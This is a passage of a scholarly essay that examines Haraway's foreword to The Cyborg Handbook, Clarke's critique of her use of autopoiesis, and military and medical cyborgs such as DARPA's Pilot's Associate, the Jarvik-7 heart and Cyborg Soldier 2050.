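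The cyborg depends on a step taken by early cybernetics, which treated animals and machines alike because both use feedback. Clarke points out that autopoiesis separates them again, because only the animal makes itself. Yet Haraway calls Lovelock's earth "auto-poietic" in the same sentence in which she describes it as blurring the lines between rock, life and technology (page xiii). In Clarke's view, she overlooks the term's technical meaning. Describing Gaia as autopoietic means keeping rock, life and technology distinct in order to study how they connect, whereas calling it a cyborg blurs those boundaries.

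Her bracketed gloss supports him because "self-maintaining" leaves out the production of components and boundary, the requirement that excludes machines. A house with a thermostat, for example, can maintain its temperature without producing its own walls.

Haraway has a partial defense, because "boundary" can mean either a system's outer edge or the line between kinds of material. A system can make its own outer edge and still mix different kinds of material inside it, as a snail does when it builds a shell out of mineral. So a self-bounded earth can blur the line between geology and life without contradiction. But the defense fails for technology, which a foreword to a book on cyborgs most needs to explain, because a satellite doesn't produce itself.

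One can also doubt that Gaia is autopoietic. Life makes much of the atmosphere, but gravity holds it in place, so it isn't obvious that the earth produces its own boundary. Clarke, who follows Margulis in calling Gaia autopoietic, would have to answer that doubt. His criticism of Haraway holds even if Gaia isn't autopoietic, because it concerns what "autopoietic" means.

### From cyborgs to companion species

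In "Cyborgs to Companion Species", which opens with notes from 2000, Haraway made cyborgs the "junior siblings" in the larger family of companion species, beings of different kinds that shape one another by living together. She counts rice, bees, tulips and gut bacteria among them, but her main example is the dog. She had already written about dogs in the 1992 essay that ends with *Mixotricha*, which describes the poor results she and her partner had when they took their two half-Labradors, Alexander Berkman and Sojourner Truth, to obedience school.

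Haraway combines two accounts of how wolves became dogs. The geneticist Robert Wayne and his colleagues compared DNA from 162 wolves and 140 dogs and concluded that dogs emerged more than 100,000 years ago. Wayne treated domestication as a human achievement, but the archaeozoologist Susan Crockford argued that wolves had largely domesticated themselves. In Crockford's account, the calmest wolves could feed on refuse near human settlements and raise their pups there, and after some generations their descendants looked and behaved like dogs. Haraway concludes that people and dogs shaped each other. Later genetic studies have generally put the split much more recently, at roughly 20,000 to 40,000 years ago, but her conclusion doesn't depend on the early date.

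Dogs also suit her purpose better than cyborgs do. She writes that they are "not a projection, nor the realization of an intention", whereas an implanted pump is the realization of an intention. By then she distinguished designed partners from undesigned ones, a distinction missing from the argument from *Mixotricha*. She did not always keep to strict biology, though. She jokes that her dog Cayenne's kisses are "a sure case" of symbiogenesis, but they have not produced a new kind of cell.

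By 2006 Haraway was defining the cyborg even more narrowly. She told Gane that it has "a pretty recent history", beginning in the late nineteenth century at the earliest. She said that people have always lived in partnerships, but not always with machines, and "I'm not a Lovelockian type." These remarks are hard to reconcile with her calling the whole earth a cyborg in the foreword, unless she meant only the earth as Lovelock's generation had come to know it.

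She also told Gane that she had turned to companion species to get away from "posthumanism", which was too easy for enthusiasts of technological enhancement to adopt. Goodeve (2017) opens a later interview with Haraway's line "I am a compostist, not a posthumanist". In *Unfinished Work*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles accepts that Haraway's interests had moved from cyborgs to companion species, but thinks the project of the 1985 manifesto had perhaps become even more important.

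### Making-with

Haraway had also grown unhappy with autopoiesis. In the Gane interview she says her graduate student Astrid Schrader, who had trained as a physicist, taught her to distrust it because "nothing self-organizes". Ten years later, in *Staying with the Trouble*, Haraway preferred "sympoiesis", or making-with. M. Beth Dempster, a Canadian graduate student in environmental studies, had suggested the term in 1998 for systems that produce things collectively and have no self-defined boundaries. In her scheme, these systems spread control among their components and can change in surprising ways, while autopoietic systems set their own boundaries and tend to be predictable and centrally controlled.

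*Mixotricha* fits the new term fairly well. Each bacterium makes its own membrane, as does the host, but no further membrane encloses them all. Haraway's best example is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which hunts at night with glowing bacteria in a pouch on its underside. Their light hides the squid's silhouette from prey below. The bacteria also help build part of the squid's body, because a young squid never develops the structures that house them unless the right bacteria infect it in the right place at the right time.

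Sympoiesis only partly answers Clarke. It gives Haraway a word for mixtures that doesn't require them to make their own boundary, so she no longer needs to call them autopoietic. But her claim that "Nothing makes itself" refutes something Maturana and Varela did not say. Their cell takes in food and energy from outside, and it can produce its own membrane while still needing others. Their theory doesn't require central control either, since a bacterium has no controller. Haraway partly concedes the point when she writes that sympoiesis and autopoiesis are not opposed as long as autopoiesis doesn't mean self-sufficiency. Clarke calls her position "a sort of compromise formation".

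Clarke's point about machines still stands. Autopoiesis distinguishes things that produce themselves from things that others produce. The distinction in sympoiesis is between making alone and making together, and a pump could belong to either category. Haraway applies sympoiesis to squid and bacteria, to scientists collaborating across disciplines and, in a conversation with Kenney, to her own vocabulary, because she developed it with other people. A word this broad can't distinguish a bacterium that grows with its host from a device that someone has to build, install and repair.

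## The handbook's military and medical cyborgs, and the field around them

Most of *The Cyborg Handbook* is about devices that people invented, paid for and installed, unlike Haraway's microbe, which nobody designed. Fuller (1996) noted in *Cyborg Anthropology*, a review of the book, that its forty-odd texts include facsimiles of medical reports and of documents from NASA and DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. Scholars of technology would normally use such papers as source material, but Gray and his co-editors printed them as chapters. A report on artificial livers appears alongside an essay on Arnold Schwarzenegger and a story about electronically enhanced pot plants.

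Fuller found the clash of jargons fruitful, though he could still easily tell the contributors "in the corduroy" from those in camouflage. Haraway's foreword prepares readers for this clash by moving from NASA to psychiatric drugs to a termite's gut in a few pages.

The editors' introduction sorts cyborg technologies into four classes, which the website Cyberartsweb reproduces from page 3:

| Class | What the technology does | Example |
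|---|---|---|
| Restorative | Restores a lost function or replaces an organ or limb | An artificial heart |
| Normalizing | Returns someone to a state that nobody can tell from normal | A hidden pacemaker that keeps an ordinary heart rhythm |
| Reconfiguring | Makes a being equal to humans but different from them | A person adapted to live under the sea |
| Enhancing | Adds to ordinary human abilities | Infantry in exoskeletons that they control by thought |

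These classes describe purposes, so one device can belong to several. An exoskeleton is restorative when it lets a paralyzed person walk and enhancing when a healthy soldier wears it. The editors call enhancement "the aim of most military and industrial research". They also count the dream of copying a mind into a computer as enhancement, although a mind with no organism would not be a cyborg under the publisher's definition.

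### The Pilot's Associate

One of the handbook's documents on enhancement is DARPA's description of the Pilot's Associate, an artificial intelligence system for fighter aircraft. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the system was one of three applications that DARPA used in 1983 to persuade Washington to pay for more computing research. It was to be a "virtual crew member" that helped with every cockpit decision where sensors and computers could be useful.

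The planners divided the work among five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One planned the mission, one monitored the aircraft, one assessed the situation outside, one proposed tactics and one communicated with the pilot. The pilot would be able to give spoken commands from a vocabulary of about fifty words, which the system had to recognize over cockpit noise.

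In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed for an air-to-air version and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft for an air-to-ground one. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs, hoping the work would help them win the contract for the next generation of fighter. In a simulated cockpit in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing.

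Faster computers could fix that, but other problems were harder. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers added a "plan and goal graph", which the software used to infer what the pilot was trying to do and choose advice to match. But the software could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would leave the aircraft, and by about 1991 it was clear that the full system would not enter service. Banks and Lizza, who had worked on the project for the Air Force, admitted in *Pilot's Associate* (1991) that the project "often needed nonexistent technology".

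DARPA later gave a more favorable account in a catalog of its successes. It reported further tests with F-15 pilots in 1992 and said that elements of the technology were going into the F-22 fighter and that the Army would use it in helicopters. The Army followed through with its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes as a five-year, $80 million contract, more than three times what DARPA had awarded Lockheed and McDonnell together in 1986.

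This history supports Haraway's claim that cyborgs came out of Cold War research, but it counts against her hope in the manifesto that they will be unfaithful to their origins, because the surviving parts of the Pilot's Associate went into other military aircraft. The Pilot's Associate was also a poor example of a cyborg in Clynes and Kline's sense, since it was meant to inform a pilot's conscious decisions and their devices were to work without the astronaut's attention. When the handbook came out in 1995, DARPA's plan was good evidence of what the armed forces wanted but much weaker evidence of how pilots had changed.

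### Barney Clark's heart

In December 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah gave Barney Clark, a 61-year-old retired dentist with a failing heart, the Jarvik-7, the first artificial heart meant to be permanent. "If I can do something for mankind, I will," Clark told a friend, according to a December 2 broadcast preserved by Retro Report.

According to Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025) in *The Total Artificial Heart*, air pressure drove a polyurethane disc in each of the artificial heart's two chambers to push the blood onward. Air lines ran out through the patient's left side to a refrigerator-sized power unit that controlled the pump's rate and pressure.

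The handbook includes a chapter on Clark by F. Andrew Gaffney and Barry J. Fenton, subtitled "a view from the medical service". The Utah team published an account in *Clinical use of the total artificial heart (1984)*. Clark had chronic lung disease as well as heart failure, and one of the artificial valves malfunctioned after the operation. He died of multiple organ failure on March 23, 1983, 112 days after the operation. His surgeon, William DeVries, implanted the next Jarvik-7 in Bill Schroeder, who took a phone call from President Reagan. Schroeder had the first of four strokes 19 days after his operation and lived for 620 days.

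Masarone and colleagues judge these first implants surgical successes but not clinical ones. They acknowledge that people may see the implants as morally questionable experiments, but note that the patients had no other treatment. According to History News Network's *Hero or Victim?*, early public interest centered on the likeness to Frankenstein, but soon shifted to an admirable patient and his stoic wife, Una Loy. Clark fits Haraway's idea of a figure well because he was both a sick man and an image people used to think about how far medicine should go.

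Clark fits Haraway's history of the cyborg less well. The Jarvik-7 came from the artificial-organ program of Willem Kolff, who had helped put an artificial heart into a dog in 1957, three years before anyone used the word "cyborg". This work began in hospitals, with patients dying of heart failure. The heart also didn't give Clark the freedom that Clynes and Kline had promised their astronaut, because he could go no farther than his air lines allowed.

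It isn't clear that the Jarvik-7 made him a cyborg in the strict sense either. Masarone and colleagues don't mention any sensor in it that tracked his body's needs. A newer heart, the Aeson, has such sensors. When more blood returns to the heart, the pressure inside the device rises, and it beats faster and pumps more, within a range of 2 to 9 liters a minute. Schroder, McCartney and colleagues (2022), in *The First Autoregulated Total Artificial Heart Implant in the United States*, report that their patient lived on one for five months and then received a transplant. Even so, *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail*, a 2026 editorial, lists impaired self-regulation among the remaining problems of artificial hearts, because they don't receive the hormonal and nervous signals that a natural heart does.

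### The living cadaver

The anthropologist Linda Hogle's chapter is about brain-dead organ donors, who have permanently lost all brain function. A ventilator can supply enough oxygen to keep the heart beating for a time, but the brain no longer controls breathing, temperature or hormones. Hospital staff have to regulate these with machines and drugs until surgeons remove the organs.

Cyberartsweb quotes passages from page 203 in which Hogle notes that people have used dead bodies for centuries, in anatomy lessons, as relics and in medicines. She argues that the "donor-cyborg" forces many people at once to think in a new way. Physicians have to balance needs against resources, health economists look for alternatives to long-term care, relatives want the loss to have some purpose, and nurses have a patient who needs a different kind of care.

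The donor meets Clynes and Kline's definition better than Clark or the fighter pilot does. External devices have become part of the body's self-regulation, and the whole system works without conscious thought. But Clynes and Kline wanted automatic regulation to free the person for higher things, and the donor is no longer a person who could be freed. The donor doesn't fit the editors' four classes. The machines restore nothing to the donor's body, since the benefit goes to whoever receives the organs.

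Haraway's view of technoscience applies to organ donors, whose status depends on law and hospital practice as well as biology. In the journal *Poroi*, Doyle writes about Gary Dockery, who had a severe brain injury from a gunshot and had supposedly woken from a seven-year coma. A neurologist explained on television that Dockery had never entirely lost consciousness. Doyle argues that such distinctions decide whether a patient is a "neomort", available for organ donation, or someone who may still have a future.

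The foreword's subtitle, "Living Together", is harder to apply to the donor. *Mixotricha* may eat some of its partners, but they live and reproduce with it first, whereas the donor gets nothing from the arrangement and can't rebel against it. A donor who consented while alive took part in the decision, but did so as a person, before becoming a cyborg.

Gray considered a related case in *Cyborg Citizen* (2001), which Nayar reviewed in *The politics of the prosthetic*. Doctors can sometimes keep a dead pregnant woman's body working until her baby is born. Gray feared that if courts could order this for dead women, they might next define living women as "primarily wombs". That step is larger than he suggests, since a living woman can refuse. But he is right that the decision belongs to courts and families and doesn't follow from what the machine can do.

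### Cyborg studies in the 1990s

The anthropologists Gary Lee Downey, Joseph Dumit and Sarah Williams wanted their discipline to study science and technology as cultures, and to stop assuming that its only subject is the human being. Fuller quotes their claim that people who rework scientific knowledge in new settings "all do science". The claim is partly true of the relatives at a donor's bedside, who have to work out for themselves what brain death means, but it exaggerates their power because they don't decide which tests establish death.

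Haraway traces cyborgs to the Cold War, but the theorist Chela Sandoval argued that colonized peoples of the Americas had developed the skills cyborg politics requires long before then. These skills include reading a dominant culture's signs, turning them to other uses and shifting between identities to survive. Haraway's manifesto had drawn on Sandoval's earlier work. Sandoval's version explains why some people might resist domination, which examples such as a pump or an expert system don't explain, but it makes machines almost irrelevant to being a cyborg.

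David Hess also stretched the word. His "low-tech cyborgs" are city people who spend much of the day connected to cars, telephones and televisions. He writes, in a line Fuller quotes, that "every age has its mythical figures" that cross the boundary between human and non-human. This places the cyborg in a long line of monsters and makes Haraway's Cold War origin story part of a longer history. But a definition that covers anyone watching television leaves out what was special about Clark, who would have died if his machine had stopped.

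Heidi Figueroa-Sarriera criticized the opposite ambition, to leave the body altogether. The roboticist Hans Moravec hoped that people could outlive their bodies by moving their minds into computers. In Fuller's summary, the mind becomes an electronic pattern and the body becomes "stuff", a waste product. Moravec and Haraway are both enthusiastic about crossing boundaries, but his plan otherwise has little in common with her cyborg, which joins the mind and body he wants to separate.

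The handbook also contains a story by Philip K. Dick, which Fuller calls a good counterpoint to celebrations of leaving the body behind. In it, a neurotic passenger lies for ten years in a faulty cryonic chamber while the ship's computer tries to keep him sane. Clynes and Kline had relied on a drug pump and a control room on earth for a similar purpose. Dick's story is fiction and so proves nothing about minds in machines, but it illustrates that somebody has to maintain the equipment, a problem Moravec's admirers tend to overlook.

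### Reviewers and critics

Fuller liked the handbook and called Haraway's foreword "image-rich". But he had lost patience with "excruciatingly banal" academic reports on *Star Trek*, and thought many contributors still relied on an old story of domination and resistance.

The Czech reviewer Miloš Dokulil wrote in 1996 that the book might seem to have fallen into his journal's philosophy pages from another planet. Czech had no settled word for "cyborg", and he was unsure how to pronounce the English one. He praised the detailed index and repeated the editors' joke that knowledge moves from thesis to antithesis to synthesis to "prosthesis". He also predicted that the internet, which no iron curtain could stop, would create problems that totalitarian censors could not solve. His hope was understandable seven years after communism fell in his country, but China and other states have since censored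 the internet quite effectively.

Csicsery-Ronay (1998) made a more searching criticism in *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink*, a review of Haraway's 1997 book that also looks back at the manifesto. He admired her for demolishing ideas of natural purity, but argued that once she had rejected every fixed source of values, there was "no guarantee that cyborgs will do good rather than harm." He found her criticism precise and her positive proposals vague. For example, she speaks of regeneration after injury, but he asked how people could have been injured if they were never whole. He also imagined her slogans about imploding boundaries reaching the centers of corporate power and wrote that the "boardrooms quake," apparently in sarcasm.

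Haraway's later complaint that readers had mistaken the manifesto for a celebration of technology answers only part of Csicsery-Ronay's objection. It shows that she never promised cyborgs would be good, but he wanted to know why they would work for justice at all, and her reminder that she had written about war in the manifesto doesn't explain that. She could reply that the motive has to come from people's politics and not from their being cyborgs. That seems reasonable, but it means that being a cyborg matters much less politically than the manifesto suggests.

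Gray's *Cyborg Citizen* tries to supply what is missing. It includes a "Cyborg Bill of Rights" and argues that protest can bring fundamental change only when people put their bodies at risk. Gray concludes that the choice is between greater democracy and horrors worse than the Holocaust and the Gulag, and Nayar calls this indisputable. But less dramatic outcomes are possible. With the Jarvik-7, an ordinary regulator protected patients without a revolution in citizenship. The manufacturer, Symbion, stopped making the device in 1990 because it failed to meet US Food and Drug Administration standards.

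### People who live with the technology

In a chapter titled *The Cyborg and the Crip*, Alison Kafer developed another objection, that writers on cyborgs use disabled people as metaphors. Earle and Shew (2024), in *Cyborg-Technology Relations*, quote her complaint that Haraway holds up disabled people as model hybrids "without any examination of what such hybridization might feel like or entail." Kafer is criticizing the manifesto. None of the foreword's four main examples is a person living with an implant, so it avoids using patients as symbols but also leaves them out.

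Sandy Stone's chapter in the handbook is more open to the criticism. Its title includes the words "how I fell in love with my prosthesis", and it describes her experience of hearing the physicist Stephen Hawking lecture through a speech synthesizer. She asked where Hawking's body ended, which is a good question, but Hawking may not have shared it.

Earle and Shew define a cyborg as someone whose body and mind contain or fundamentally rely on a technology that makes important parts of their life possible. They include people who use wheelchairs, ostomy bags or psychiatric drugs, but not everyone who wears warm clothes. By their definition, a person is still a cyborg when the device is off or broken. The poet Jillian Weise, who has been stalked, describes being afraid at night when she takes off her prosthetic leg, because she could not run from an intruder. She calls enthusiasts who want to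 be cyborgs "tryborgs", and says they admire exoskeletons, "which none of us use", and overlook people on dialysis.

This definition is more useful than Hess's because it identifies people for whom repairs, batteries and insurance are urgent. Earle and Shew go further and argue that only cyborgs can adequately describe what it is like to be one. Their argument is convincing for fear and pain, but outsiders can still find out who funded a device or whether its sensor is accurate. Their rule also doesn't work for Hogle's donors, who have no experience to report.

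### Cyborg soldiers since 2019

In October 2019 the US Defense Department published *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, the result of a year-long study by Peter Emanuel and colleagues. Erdener, in *Human/Machine Fusions and the Future of the Cyborg*, analyzes it in detail. Emanuel and colleagues expected four technologies to be feasible by 2050 or earlier:

- eye implants that see beyond the visible spectrum and identify targets
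- a network of implanted sensors that controls the muscles
- ear implants that extend hearing and carry silent speech
- a direct two-way link between the brain and machines such as drones

The muscle network would begin as a treatment for injuries, but might eventually let another person or a computer move the soldier's body. This would be the psychosis pump of 1960 on a larger scale, since the feedback loop would again depend on somebody else's judgment. Emanuel and colleagues raised some of the ethical problems, including whether the armed forces could compel a soldier to accept an enhancement or have one removed.

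They also expected restorative devices to "acclimatize the population", and recommended investing in film, literature and other media to improve the public image of cyborgs. Restorative technology, the first of the handbook editors' four classes, would thus help the public accept enhancing technology, the last. Erdener objects that war creates disabled veterans, whose injuries then justify research for further war. Her argument has force, but a veteran who needs a working arm still has good reason to want one, even if the research also serves war.

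Emanuel and colleagues cite Haraway to support the point that a person with a pacemaker counts as a cyborg. Haraway had hoped that people could turn a military idea against its makers, but now military planners were borrowing from her. Erdener concludes that mixing humans and machines isn't liberating in itself. She prefers "calculated illegibility", which means choosing when to be hard for institutions to read and classify.

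Erdener's example is the Cyborg Foundation, which the artists Neil Harbisson and Moon Ribas founded in 2010. Harbisson, who sees in shades of grey, has an antenna in his skull that turns light, including infrared and ultraviolet, into sound. Ribas had implants that vibrated whenever there was an earthquake, and she performed dances based on the vibrations before having the implants removed. Neither device has an obvious practical use, which is part of their appeal for Erdener. But she admits that companies or the Defense Department could take over such inventions. Harbisson also persuaded the British government to accept the antenna in his passport photograph, which made him easier to classify.

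*Cyborg Soldier 2050* is a forecast, and Erdener calls it a "political vision board". So far the armed forces have gone further with machines that work beside people or do their jobs than with cyborg soldiers. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. Breaking Defense (2024) reported plans for human and AI pilots to fight together, and quoted an official who expected such software to add to human functions without necessarily replacing them. Aerospace America described later trials in the same aircraft, which tested whether AI agents trained in simplified simulations could evade missiles.

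The idea of the Pilot's Associate has also returned. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) describes AlphaMosaic, a system of cooperating AI agents that the company Leidos has demonstrated on an F-15EX and hopes to field in 2027. Like the Pilot's Associate, it does not alter the pilot's body. A jet that flies itself is even further from the cyborg of 1960, because it requires no organism.
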